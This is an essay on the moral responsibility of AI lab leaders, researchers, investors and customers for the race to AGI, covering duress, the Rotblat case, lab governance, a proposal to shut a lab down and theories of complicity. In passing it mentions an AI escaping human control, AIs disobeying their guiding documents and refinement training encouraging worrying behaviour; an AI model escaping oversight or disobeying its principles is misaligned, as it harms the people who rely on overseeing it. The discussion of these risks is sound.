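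This is a weak excuse, because nobody can have been forced to act by a situation that has not arisen. It is better as a justification, and announcing the change beforehand was more honest than keeping the promise on paper and breaking it under pressure. The new policy also includes commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. A lab that defends its conduct by pointing to competition ought to make promises of that kind, since they would not bind it in the situation it says it fears, where its competitors do not do the same.

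### Helping to start the race

Duress normally excuses less if you helped to create the threat. Suppose someone joins a violent gang, and its boss later threatens to kill them unless they take part in a robbery. English law denies the defence of duress to people who joined criminals when they should have foreseen this sort of pressure, even if the threat is as real as one made to a bank clerk during a robbery. So whether the race excuses a lab depends partly on how the lab came to be in it.

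In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The result was OpenAI. According to Fortune (2023), Musk had hoped it would be a counterweight to Google's dominance of AI. Musk later started another competitor, xAI.

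The founders were also afraid of each other. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* includes an email to Musk in which two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, could create one. They told Musk that, for the same reason, it would be a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure that allowed him to become a dictator.

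Anthropic gave a similar reason for building frontier models in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which argues that much safety research needs the largest models, so careful researchers have to work at a lab that can build them. It also warns that rapid progress could set off "competitive races" in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy AI systems. Before they left OpenAI, members of Anthropic's founding team had developed scaling laws, which showed that AI models improve predictably with size and training data, and had led the work on GPT-3, one of the first modern large language models. This work gave rivals a good reason to spend more on bigger models.

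These founders can't easily say that the race trapped them. Nobody threatened Altman in 2015, and he could have stayed out. Anthropic's founders had published a warning about what a race might do. But joining a gang for the money is different from joining in the hope of making it less violent. The founders said they wanted to reduce a danger that already existed, and Google was going to work on AI with or without them. That may justify their decision if they were right about the danger and about their own effect on it. If they were wrong, their aim does little to excuse them for giving in to pressures they could see coming.

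Like anyone who has helped to create a dilemma, a founder might be right to keep a lab open now and still be to blame for the position it is in. A leader who took over later is less to blame, though they presumably knew what sort of company they were joining.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project is a good test of the excuse, because many of its scientists believed they were racing Nazi Germany. Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had begun studying in Britain whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Miller's *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes him as saying he convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany.

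Rotblat went on to work at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his article *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he describes a dinner there in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. He also concluded, from how long the work was taking the Americans, that the Germans were very unlikely to build a bomb first.

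Rotblat didn't leave the project at once. In *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life, he explains that he was unhappy about the work but couldn't rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he asked to go. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He refuted it and they conceded that it was worthless, but they forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

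Rotblat wondered why his colleagues stayed, since many of them had also joined because of Germany. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid of damaging their careers. He adds that all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This account is one man's memory, forty years later, of conversations he had either before he announced his departure or long afterwards, because he could not discuss the subject in between.

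The argument about Japan is serious, but it is not the one that brought these scientists to Los Alamos. Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war in 1942, and Los Alamos opened in 1943, so the scientists were never really racing anyone. We can hardly blame them for not knowing this at the start. But a person who does something dangerous only because of a rival has a duty to keep checking that the rival is still competing. Groves did send a mission to Europe to investigate the German programme, and in November 1944 it found documents in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. By then the project had other purposes, and it continued.

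Checking is therefore not much use unless a lab has decided what it will do with the answer. Rotblat joined for one reason and left when it no longer applied. A lab could similarly write down which rivals it is worried about and what it would have to learn about them before it stopped. Otherwise it can keep replacing one rival with another. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, but *Against racing to AGI* reports that Altman now stresses, as Amodei does, the need for democratic countries to develop AGI before authoritarian ones such as China. It also cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good public evidence in 2025 that China was racing to build AGI. That may have changed, but a lab that uses China as its excuse ought to find out.

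*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that knowing more about rivals can be dangerous. In the example with two bitter enemies, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows how able both of them are. A team that finds its rival close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. But the paper's model assumes that everybody is racing. Rotblat needed to know whether the Germans were racing at all, and someone who learns that a rival has stopped has less reason to hurry.

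The comparison with Los Alamos also fails in an important way, because AI labs constantly react to each other, whereas nothing that happened at Los Alamos made the Germans give up. A leader who sees rivals racing may partly be seeing the effect of their own lab, so they also have to ask whether the rivals would stop if their lab did. Part of the answer is public, since Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. If both mean it, each has some reason to think the other would accept a rule that bound them both.

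Rotblat also wanted a weapon that nobody would use. Apart from the fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere, an unused bomb could deter Germany without killing anyone, whereas a second dangerous AGI deters nobody. Rotblat's rival was Hitler, and fear of another AI company is a weaker excuse unless that company is likely to be much more careless.

Rotblat did not think he had shown he could be trusted in such a situation. He was not an absolute pacifist, and forty years later he could not guarantee he would behave differently if it happened again. He thought people tended to abandon their morals once a war had started, so the important thing was to prevent the situation from arising. He could do little about the one he was already in. The project continued after he left and tested a bomb less than seven months later. By contrast, the leader in the shutdown case can take a whole lab out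 of the race.

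## Could the leader have shut the company down, and would it have helped?

The shutdown case assumes that the leader can close the lab. Real chief executives share that power with directors and shareholders, and it makes little sense to blame people for not doing what they couldn't do. But an executive who can't close a lab alone may still be at fault for never proposing it, just as we might blame a train passenger who couldn't stop the train but saw the danger and never told the driver.

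### Who can close a lab?

Anthropic's arrangements are the easiest to check because the company had to describe them when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which lets them choose the other directors. People who buy ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

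In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, dissolving a company normally takes a majority of the board and then a majority of the shareholders' votes. If those default rules apply, four of the seven directors and four of the seven founders could close Anthropic, even if every outside shareholder objected. Dario Amodei has one vote in each group, so he can't close the company alone, but he would need to persuade only three other directors and three other founders. His sister Daniela, the company's president, belongs to both groups.

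The Trust has less power to close the lab than its right to choose four of the seven directors suggests. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they could close the lab only by choosing directors who wanted to close it. For one of the four seats, a board committee can reject the Trust's choice and let the employees decide, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Trustees determined to close the lab could therefore count on only three seats. In October they had still not filled all four, because nobody had replaced a director who resigned in May, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks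 looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Directors who closed a profitable business would normally expect shareholders to sue. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so high that the directors would have failed in their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he would run the company badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that worry against the price. Closing a company is more drastic than refusing an offer, and nobody has tested whether the law would protect directors who did it.

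OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. It took that form in October 2025, and in May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its original structure (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so it could in principle install a board willing to stop. But at the time of the change, nearly all of the Foundation's own directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would have had to overrule themselves.

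Demis Hassabis can most plausibly say that he couldn't close his lab, because Google DeepMind is only one part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Anthropic's founders have the weakest case for saying this, because they together hold most of the power to close the company, though no single founder can do it alone.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

No frontier lab has ever closed itself. The closest anyone has come to testing the power to close one was the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, when a nonprofit board still controlled the company directly. Investors had to accept that the company's charter "always comes first", according to Fortune (2023). Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* says that the charter also gave the board the power to halt work on AGI. Less than two months before the crisis, its writer asked board member Helen Toner whether she would ever really use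 that power, and she avoided the question.

On Friday November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president and the sixth director, resigned in solidarity.

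The quarrel had been building for weeks. Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board over a research paper that he reportedly saw as critical of OpenAI, according to The Daily Beast. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, Toner testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including Altman's resistance to its oversight, rather than any single cause. Fortune (2026) reports both her evidence and Sutskever's.

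The board soon lost control of events. Over the weekend it appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, then offered to set up a new research division for Altman and Brockman. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two men came back, and many were ready to follow them to Microsoft. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) report in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and also threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Within days Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo was the only one of the four on the new board.

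During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever later recalled under oath that Toner had replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that these did not qualify. Toner's reading of the mission was reasonable, because the mission was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI's charter allows for the possibility that somebody else will build it.

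OpenAI's board was not trying to close the company, so a commenter on the forum LessWrong is wrong to conclude from these events that closing a lab has been tried and doesn't work. Toner was describing what the mission allowed, not what the board planned, and a board that wanted to close the company would be unlikely to hire a new chief executive. Shear said that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner wrote afterwards that they "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", according to Fortune (2023).

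The directors considered giving up OpenAI's independence. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified they discussed a merger with Anthropic, which at first expressed "excitement". The talks soon collapsed. Marketing AI Institute adds that Sutskever said Toner suggested the merger, and that she disputes this.

During the crisis, OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone work for his successor, and Microsoft was ready to hire everybody. If the board had tried to close OpenAI that week, most of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft. A leader who wanted to shut the company down, however, would be in Altman's position, not the board's. OpenAI's employees sided with a popular chief executive against directors who would not explain themselves. A popular chief executive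 who wanted to close the lab, and explained why, would start with much more support than the board had. But Altman was offering his staff the chance to continue their work, and this leader would be asking them to give it up.

### A proposal to close on purpose

In June 2026, the writer Michael Dickens argued in *A frontier AI company should shut down* that any one of the leading companies should close and tell everyone why. His draft announcement for the company begins "Powerful AI could end the human race". The company then says it doesn't know how to make the technology safe and is closing because it doesn't want to be responsible for building "the thing that kills us all".

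Dickens thinks a shutdown would shock governments more than warnings have. Companies have warned about extinction while raising money and releasing new models, which makes their warnings easy to dismiss. It would be much harder to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that shut itself down over the danger. He also thinks a shutdown would put pressure on rivals. At least three of the companies have said something like "we might prefer to slow down, but the others would plough ahead", and that excuse would be weaker once one of the others had stopped.

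He admits that closing one company probably wouldn't lead to a slowdown or to sensible regulation, but he claims it has a better chance than racing while doing a little safety research on the side. He asks why the labs would be able to slow down later if competition prevents them from doing so now.

### Staff, rivals and the state

The most obvious objection to shutting down is that the lab's people and technology would end up with its rivals, as OpenAI's nearly did. Even if the leader deleted the lab's models before closing it, its researchers would keep their knowledge, and California law generally does not let employers stop former staff from joining a competitor. Computing power would move too. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and if Anthropic stopped using those chips, their owners would presumably rent them to somebody else.

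One commenter replies that surprisingly few researchers understand how to build these models, so progress would slow noticeably if Anthropic's researchers refused to push capabilities further. This is plausible, but closing the company wouldn't ensure that they refused, because a researcher who disagreed with the shutdown could be working for a rival the following week.

Other commenters expect the public to see the closure as a failure. People might say the company knew it couldn't win and was making excuses. Another commenter imagines the head of a less scrupulous lab telling investors the next day that AI is now so powerful that a competitor shut itself down, and that their own lab has a new technique for building it safely. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the White House at the time, so some readers worried that closing would look like surrender.

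How people read a closure depends on how much the company gives up. A lab running out of money loses little by closing, so people would learn little from its announcement. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. Few people would think such a company had closed because it was failing. But one commenter thinks supposedly serious people might dismiss such a costly step as madness, and that the press would be outraged at the company for ruining its investors and the economy. The commenter also notes that hundreds of experts have already signed warnings about extinction without changing the public debate much.

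A commenter expects the United States government to demand the models, chips and research on national security grounds, and to give them to whichever company or agency has the best political connections. Dickens thinks there's perhaps a 50% chance that this wouldn't happen, though he says he hasn't thought about it much. He argues that most of the government doesn't take AGI seriously, and that it would struggle to build an organisation as good as the leading labs. His critic replies that officials only need to see that the technology has military uses, and could hand it to another contractor, such as OpenAI.

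Dickens wrote in June, before the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. A government that pays more attention to AI is more likely to listen to a lab that closes, but also more likely to seize what the lab leaves behind.

A commenter asked whether any tobacco company had shut down once everyone knew that smoking kills, and Dickens couldn't find an example. The nearest case he found was Patagonia, which kept selling clothes after its owners gave 98% of its shares, all of them non-voting, to a nonprofit that fights climate change.

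### How likely would a pause have to be?

Dickens doesn't estimate the chance that closing a lab would stop the race, but we can work out how high it would have to be. Let *s* be the chance that closing the leader's lab brings about a coordinated pause, meaning an enforced halt or slowdown that binds all the leading developers. Suppose the pause would cut the risk of catastrophe to 10%. Without a pause, the risk after closing is still 30%.

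If we write *s* as a fraction, the average risk after closing is 30 − 20*s* percent. If the lab stays in the race, the risk is 25 + *x* percent, where *x* is again the number of percentage points the lab adds by making everyone hurry. Closing is therefore safer whenever 20*s* + *x* is greater than 5. If *x* is 2, *s* has to be above 15%.

The answer depends heavily on *x* and on how well the pause works:

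| Risk added by the lab's presence (*x*) | Pause cuts the risk to 5% | To 10% | To 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | *s* above 20% | above 25% | above 50% |
| 2 points | above 12% | above 15% | above 30% |
| 4 points | above 4% | above 5% | above 10% |

Whether closing is safer also depends on where the lab's researchers go. If *x* is 2 and they all join the most careful rival, the risk without a pause is 27.5%, and a 3% chance of a pause is enough to make closing safer. If they all join the most reckless rival, the risk without a pause is 32.5%, and the chance of a pause has to be above 24%. A leader who is thinking of closing should therefore work hard to influence where the staff go, which makes OpenAI's abandoned merger with Anthropic easier to understand.

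The formula overstates the case for closing in one way, because it assumes that there will be no pause if the lab stays. A lab that stays can campaign for a pause too, and officials may listen to a company that knows the latest models. If *x* is 2 and there is a 10% chance of a pause with the lab still in the race, closing has to raise that chance to about 24%.

It is a lot to expect one shutdown announcement to bring about a pause that binds all the leading developers, since that would need the agreement of at least the American and Chinese governments. Even some sympathetic readers who commented on *A frontier AI company should shut down* doubted that the public would take much notice. On the other hand, several heads of rival labs have said that they would accept rules that applied to everyone, so a closure would put pressure on people who claim to be half persuaded already. The chance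 that a closure would lead to such a pause could be 2% or 20%, and nobody has good evidence for either figure. If the leader's lab is much safer than its rivals, the case for closing it as a signal is therefore weak unless its presence also speeds up the race a good deal.

But the case for closing is strong if the lab is only slightly safer than its rivals. If the lab has a 28% risk and its rivals 30%, staying makes the world only half a point safer. Closing is then better, even if *x* is zero, as long as it has more than a 2.5% chance of bringing about a pause. So it matters a lot which company closes, although Dickens says he doesn't care. The best candidate is a rich and successful lab that is no more careful than the others. An announcement from a company that had always played down the danger might also surprise people more than one from Anthropic, whose staff have warned of it for years.

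Timing also matters, because a company can close only once. Some commenters think a closure would have an effect only if people could already see other signs of danger, such as a serious accident. But waiting for an accident is risky, because if AI systems are doing most of the research by then, development might be moving too fast for governments to respond.

### Stopping without closing

A lab could stop building more dangerous models without shutting down. It could halt all new training and keep selling the models it already has. It could also improve their safety, for example by making them more reliable and harder to misuse. One commenter suggests presenting this as a new idea of the frontier, like building a sturdier plane instead of a faster one.

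A halt avoids several of the problems with closing. The researchers keep their jobs, the lab keeps its chips, and the government has less reason to step in. The lab can also start again if it was wrong about the danger. But because a halt can be reversed, rivals and governments may take it less seriously than a closure. It also might not last, because customers will leave for better models. Anthropic has told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

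In an even milder proposal, Anthropic could announce that its current generation is the last it will train from scratch, and that later releases will only refine it. Developers refine models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The commenter who suggests the proposal thinks this encourages worrying behaviour more than the original training does, and a lab that could only refine its models might do much more of it. Anthropic would also still be in the race, though moving more slowly.

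Dickens suggests a more ambitious version, in which the company spends all its remaining money on safety research and on getting others to cooperate. The usual objection is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. He answers that much of the research doesn't need them, that the lab would still have its existing models, and that it could make deals with other companies for access to theirs. His hope for such deals may be optimistic, since rivals would have little reason to share their best models with a company campaigning to stop them.

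Even so, the research could make a large difference. Suppose again that *x* is 2, so the risk is 27% if the lab stays in the race. If the halted lab's research cut the risk each rival poses from 30% to below 27%, halting would be safer than racing even without a pause. This would require the rivals to use the research, and a lab with Anthropic's commitments couldn't spend all its cash on safety, because it would still owe its suppliers for computing power. But cutting the risk by a tenth is not an absurd goal for one of the world's richest AI companies if it worked on nothing else.

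A leader would also find it harder to say that this was impossible. Dissolving a company normally takes a shareholder vote, but the chief executive and the board decide which models to train as part of running the business. A chief executive without the votes to close the lab can still propose that it stop training new models, and can resign and tell the public why if the directors refuse.

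## Who shares the blame when many people contribute?

A leader who keeps a lab open can't train a frontier model alone. Researchers design it, investors pay for the chips, and customers pay to use it. If the model eventually kills everyone, nearly every one of these people could truthfully have said that it would have happened without their help.

So many officials contribute to government policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) calls this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation, but Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He would rather ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly.

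This works well when somebody did something seriously wrong, but less well for the pharmacy chain, which seemed to deserve more blame than its managers' minor faults add up to. Either part of the harm was bad luck, or the chain itself is also to blame.

### Can a company itself be to blame?

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can itself be blamed. A company has a chart of who reports to whom and rules about which decisions count as its own. When people follow these procedures, their separate acts become a decision that the company makes for its own reasons. For example, a director may vote to launch a model to please a colleague, while the company launches it to win customers.

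Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, add that a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose a lab's policy is to stop training a model if it could do catastrophic harm and the safeguards would fail to contain it. Three directors consider the latest model:

| | Could it do catastrophic harm? | Would the safeguards fail? | Should training stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
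| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director applies the policy correctly. But if the board votes only on the last question, the lab will keep training the model even though most directors think it could be catastrophic and most think the safeguards would not contain it. If the board votes on the first two questions and then applies the policy, training will stop, although only one director wanted that. The fault in the first case lies in how the board makes decisions, and we would miss it by examining each director separately.

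List and Pettit think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can judge what is at stake, and controls what it does. A frontier lab seems to meet these conditions, since it has policies on dangerous models, employs people to measure the danger, and can stop training. Although a company can't feel guilty, it can respond to blame by changing its procedures.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the objection that blaming a group may be unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. Blaming a lab would be unjust if that meant blaming its receptionist, but we can criticise the board's procedures without blaming the receptionist. Punishing a lab fairly is harder, because a fine large enough to hurt it might also put the receptionist out of work.

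Blaming the company need not let its leader hide behind it, because blame is not a fixed amount to divide up. If two people plan and commit a murder together, each is fully to blame. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, say that people who jointly commit a wrong each bear full responsibility for it. The leader may also have designed the procedures that failed. A leader has the strongest case for blaming the company instead if they argued for stopping and were outvoted.

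### Does your own part have to make a difference?

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else or by a group. Philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice has to make any difference to what happens.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that I am accountable for what we do together "independently of the actual difference I make", a principle Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018). One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which killed tens of thousands of people. So many aircraft took part that the firestorm would probably have been much the same without any one of them. Kutz still holds each crew member accountable, because each intentionally took part in what they did together. This doesn't mean that we should treat every crew member as a mass murderer. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*,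 the bombers have a moral connection to the firestorm that somebody at home in Iowa lacks, and they should respond to it with at least regret and self-scrutiny.

Kutz applies the same idea to employees. In one of his examples, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them end up in land mines. In another, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, does research for the US Defense Department in a university laboratory and says she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks neither can disown the larger project, because their work makes sense only as part of it.

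Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too much on psychology, since some people are so good at deceiving themselves that they can separate their work from its purpose without any strain. She would ask instead whether their description of the job is coherent. A basketball player can commit fouls, but can't reject the rules altogether and still be playing basketball. Similarly, someone whose job is to make the next model more capable can't coherently claim to have no part in the race.

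Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks that an accomplice must make a causal contribution to what the principal does. If I try to help a burglar and my help has no effect, I have done something wrong, but I am not complicit in the burglary. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies with the American case of a judge named Tally, whose brothers-in-law had set out to kill a man. Tally learned of a telegram warning the victim and told the telegraph operator not to deliver it. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved the man. The court held that depriving him of "a single chance of life" was enough. Kutz agrees that Tally was complicit but denies that he necessarily caused the death. In his view, it is enough that Tally's actions could have contributed to it.

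Most people who build frontier models meet either test, because they contribute to the models and, by hastening AGI, may deprive everyone of a chance that safety research would have given them. The dispute matters more for a researcher who spends three years on a training method that the lab then abandons. Kutz could call this researcher complicit in the lab's project, while Gardner would say that the researcher only tried to contribute. But a colleague whose method worked may have taken exactly the same risk when they both started, so it would be odd to judge their decisions to join very differently.

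Gardner also replies to the argument that somebody else would do it anyway. An arms dealer can justify a sale by pointing to worse sales that it prevented, but only if the dealer made the sale for that reason, and most arms dealers just want the money. The leader in the shutdown case passes this test if the lab really stays open to keep AGI out of more reckless hands. An engineer who joined the same lab for the salary could not use the leader's justification, even if hiring the engineer made everyone safer. That seems right as a judgement of the engineer, but less convincing as a reason why the engineer should not have joined.

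### Whose wrong would an accident be?

An accomplice needs a principal, and it is not obvious who that would be if an AI killed everyone by accident. If the AI were a responsible agent, it could be the principal, and its makers would be accomplices to its crime. Gardner defines killing roughly as causing a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else, and he thinks that people can kill by accident. If the AI were not a responsible agent, it would not count as "someone else," so the lab itself would seem to be the killer. An abnormal event can break the causal chain between an act and a death, but a lab could hardly call an AI's escape from human control abnormal if its own staff had warned for years that this could happen.

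If the leading lab wrongly exposes eight billion people to a risk, it is already the principal in that wrong, even if no catastrophe follows. Someone who buys drinks for a coach driver about to start work contributes to dangerous driving, even though both hope the passengers get home. Similarly, people can be complicit in a reckless AI project without wanting it to hurt anybody.

This view is harder to apply to the race as a whole. Gardner suggests we might think of the arms industry as the principal and each dealer as a small part of it, and we could say the same of the AI industry. But AI labs are trying to beat each other, and Kutz's account depends on people taking part in something together, so it explains shared blame among colleagues better than among rivals. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* argues that some harms, perhaps including over-farming, come from people with no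 organisation or common aim, in which case we have to identify those responsible by what they cause. In the AI race, a lab that made its rivals hurry could share the blame for a catastrophe at one of them, while a lab that competed without affecting anyone else's speed or methods would bear much less of it.

### From the chief executive to the customer

Lepora and Goodin offer a way to grade complicity. According to *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, a set of notes on their book, blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula:

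blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The bank clerk at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame, because the clerk's responsibility factor is zero. People are responsible only if they act voluntarily and know, or could and should have found out, that they are contributing and that what they are contributing to is wrong.

It would be a mistake to put precise numbers into this formula. Taken literally, the second half ignores badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's. In the first half, human extinction is so bad that almost any contribution would produce an enormous total. The factors are more useful as a checklist. If the wrong is exposing everyone to the danger of AGI, its badness is the same for all five people below, but the other answers differ:

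| | Knows the danger? | Contribution | Part in the plan | Wants the lab to reach AGI first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Yes | Very large | Makes it | Yes |
| Capabilities researcher | Usually | Small, occasionally decisive | Mostly follows it | Often |
| Safety researcher | Yes | May reduce the danger | Follows it, may change it | Not necessarily |
| Investor | Should know | Large if early | Little without a board seat | Usually |
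| Paying customer | Often not | Tiny | None | Rarely |

Lepora and Goodin measure how central a contribution is by taking all the ways the harm could happen, weighting them by probability, and calculating what share depends on that contribution. In the shutdown case, the leader's lab contributes 2.5 percentage points of the 25% risk, so a tenth of the danger depends directly on keeping that lab open. Each rival accounts for 30% of the danger. This measures the leader's involvement in a possible catastrophe, but leaves out the danger that the lab removes by competing with worse labs.

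A capabilities researcher, whose job is to make models more powerful, usually has less say. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, 2013) compares a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it purely for pay. Both are complicit, but the first helped to make the plan. It also reduces the researcher's blame that any disaster would depend on other people's later decisions. But nobody can undiscover a better training method, and staff who change jobs can take it to a rival.

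The person who does the worst thing is not always the most to blame. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, a man forces another man to kill a woman by threatening to kill the second man's wife. The killer does something worse, but the man who made the threat deserves more blame. A manager who threatens to sack anyone who delays a dangerous launch could also be more to blame than the engineer who carries it out, although the threat of being sacked is a much weaker excuse than a threat to kill someone's wife.

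A safety researcher may make the lab less dangerous and still help it to do wrong. Lepora and Goodin think that merely keeping company with wrongdoers becomes complicity if it encourages them. Well-known safety researchers might reassure customers and regulators, which would help the lab build the next model sooner. The researcher might still be right to stay, just as an aid agency might be right to supply a warlord if people would otherwise starve. But *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* reports that they would want the agency to recognise that the lesser evil is an evil. Gardner would consider at least some justifications before calling anyone an accomplice, so he might clear the same researcher of complicity.

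Investors contribute most when a lab couldn't train its next model without their money. Someone who buys shares from another investor gives the lab no money directly, though demand for its shares makes it easier for the lab to raise more. Anyone who bought shares after Anthropic's filing warned of existential risks could and should have known about those risks.

Customers are the hardest to judge. Suppose a lab spends $200 billion on the way to AGI and one customer pays it $1,000 over several years, which is one two-hundred-millionth of the money. A 2.5% chance of catastrophe means 200 million expected deaths, so the customer's share would be one. But by the leader's figures, the lab saves 400 million expected lives on balance by staying in the race, which would give the customer credit for two of them. Few customers deserve the blame or the credit, because the risk doesn't rise evenly with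 every dollar and most of them are only trying to get work done. A customer who knows about the danger still has a reason to find out which lab is safer before paying one.

### Can it be right to work at a harmful lab?

When Carlsmith explained in 2025 why he was joining Anthropic, he said he thought the company did more good than harm, but that his decision didn't depend on that. As a first guess, someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing, but a particular person's work may counteract it.

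A variation on the shutdown case shows how this could happen. Suppose a lab has a one in four chance of winning, and a 40% risk of catastrophe if it wins, compared with 30% for its rivals. A safety researcher who cuts the lab's risk to 39.9% reduces the total risk by 0.025 percentage points. If the same work makes the lab's products more attractive and raises its chance of winning by 0.1 points, that adds back 0.01 points of risk. The researcher still saves about 1.2 million expected lives, although the world would be safer without the lab. A capabilities researcher who only made this lab more likely to win would do harm, but could do good at the leader's safer lab if the work didn't speed up the race too much.

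Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution. He admits that the work may not reduce the risk much, because the worst danger probably comes from AIs that disobey such documents. He also worried that working there would limit what he could say in public. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval to write about his work there, but could otherwise write freely in his own name. If the arrangement didn't work in practice, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

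One commenter thought Carlsmith's essay read like a complete argument against joining Anthropic and accused him of "tying himself in knots" to reach the opposite conclusion. Another answered that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight. The second reading is fairer, since listing the objections to a decision doesn't show that you secretly accept them.

The first critic's better point was that Carlsmith had an obvious alternative: he could work against the labs by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith discusses this kind of work and supports restraining AI development, but he thinks somebody also has to learn how to make AI safe, and that people inside the labs can help with restraint too. That answers the claim that nobody should work at a lab, but it doesn't show that he would do more good inside one. He says himself that he might do more valuable work elsewhere.

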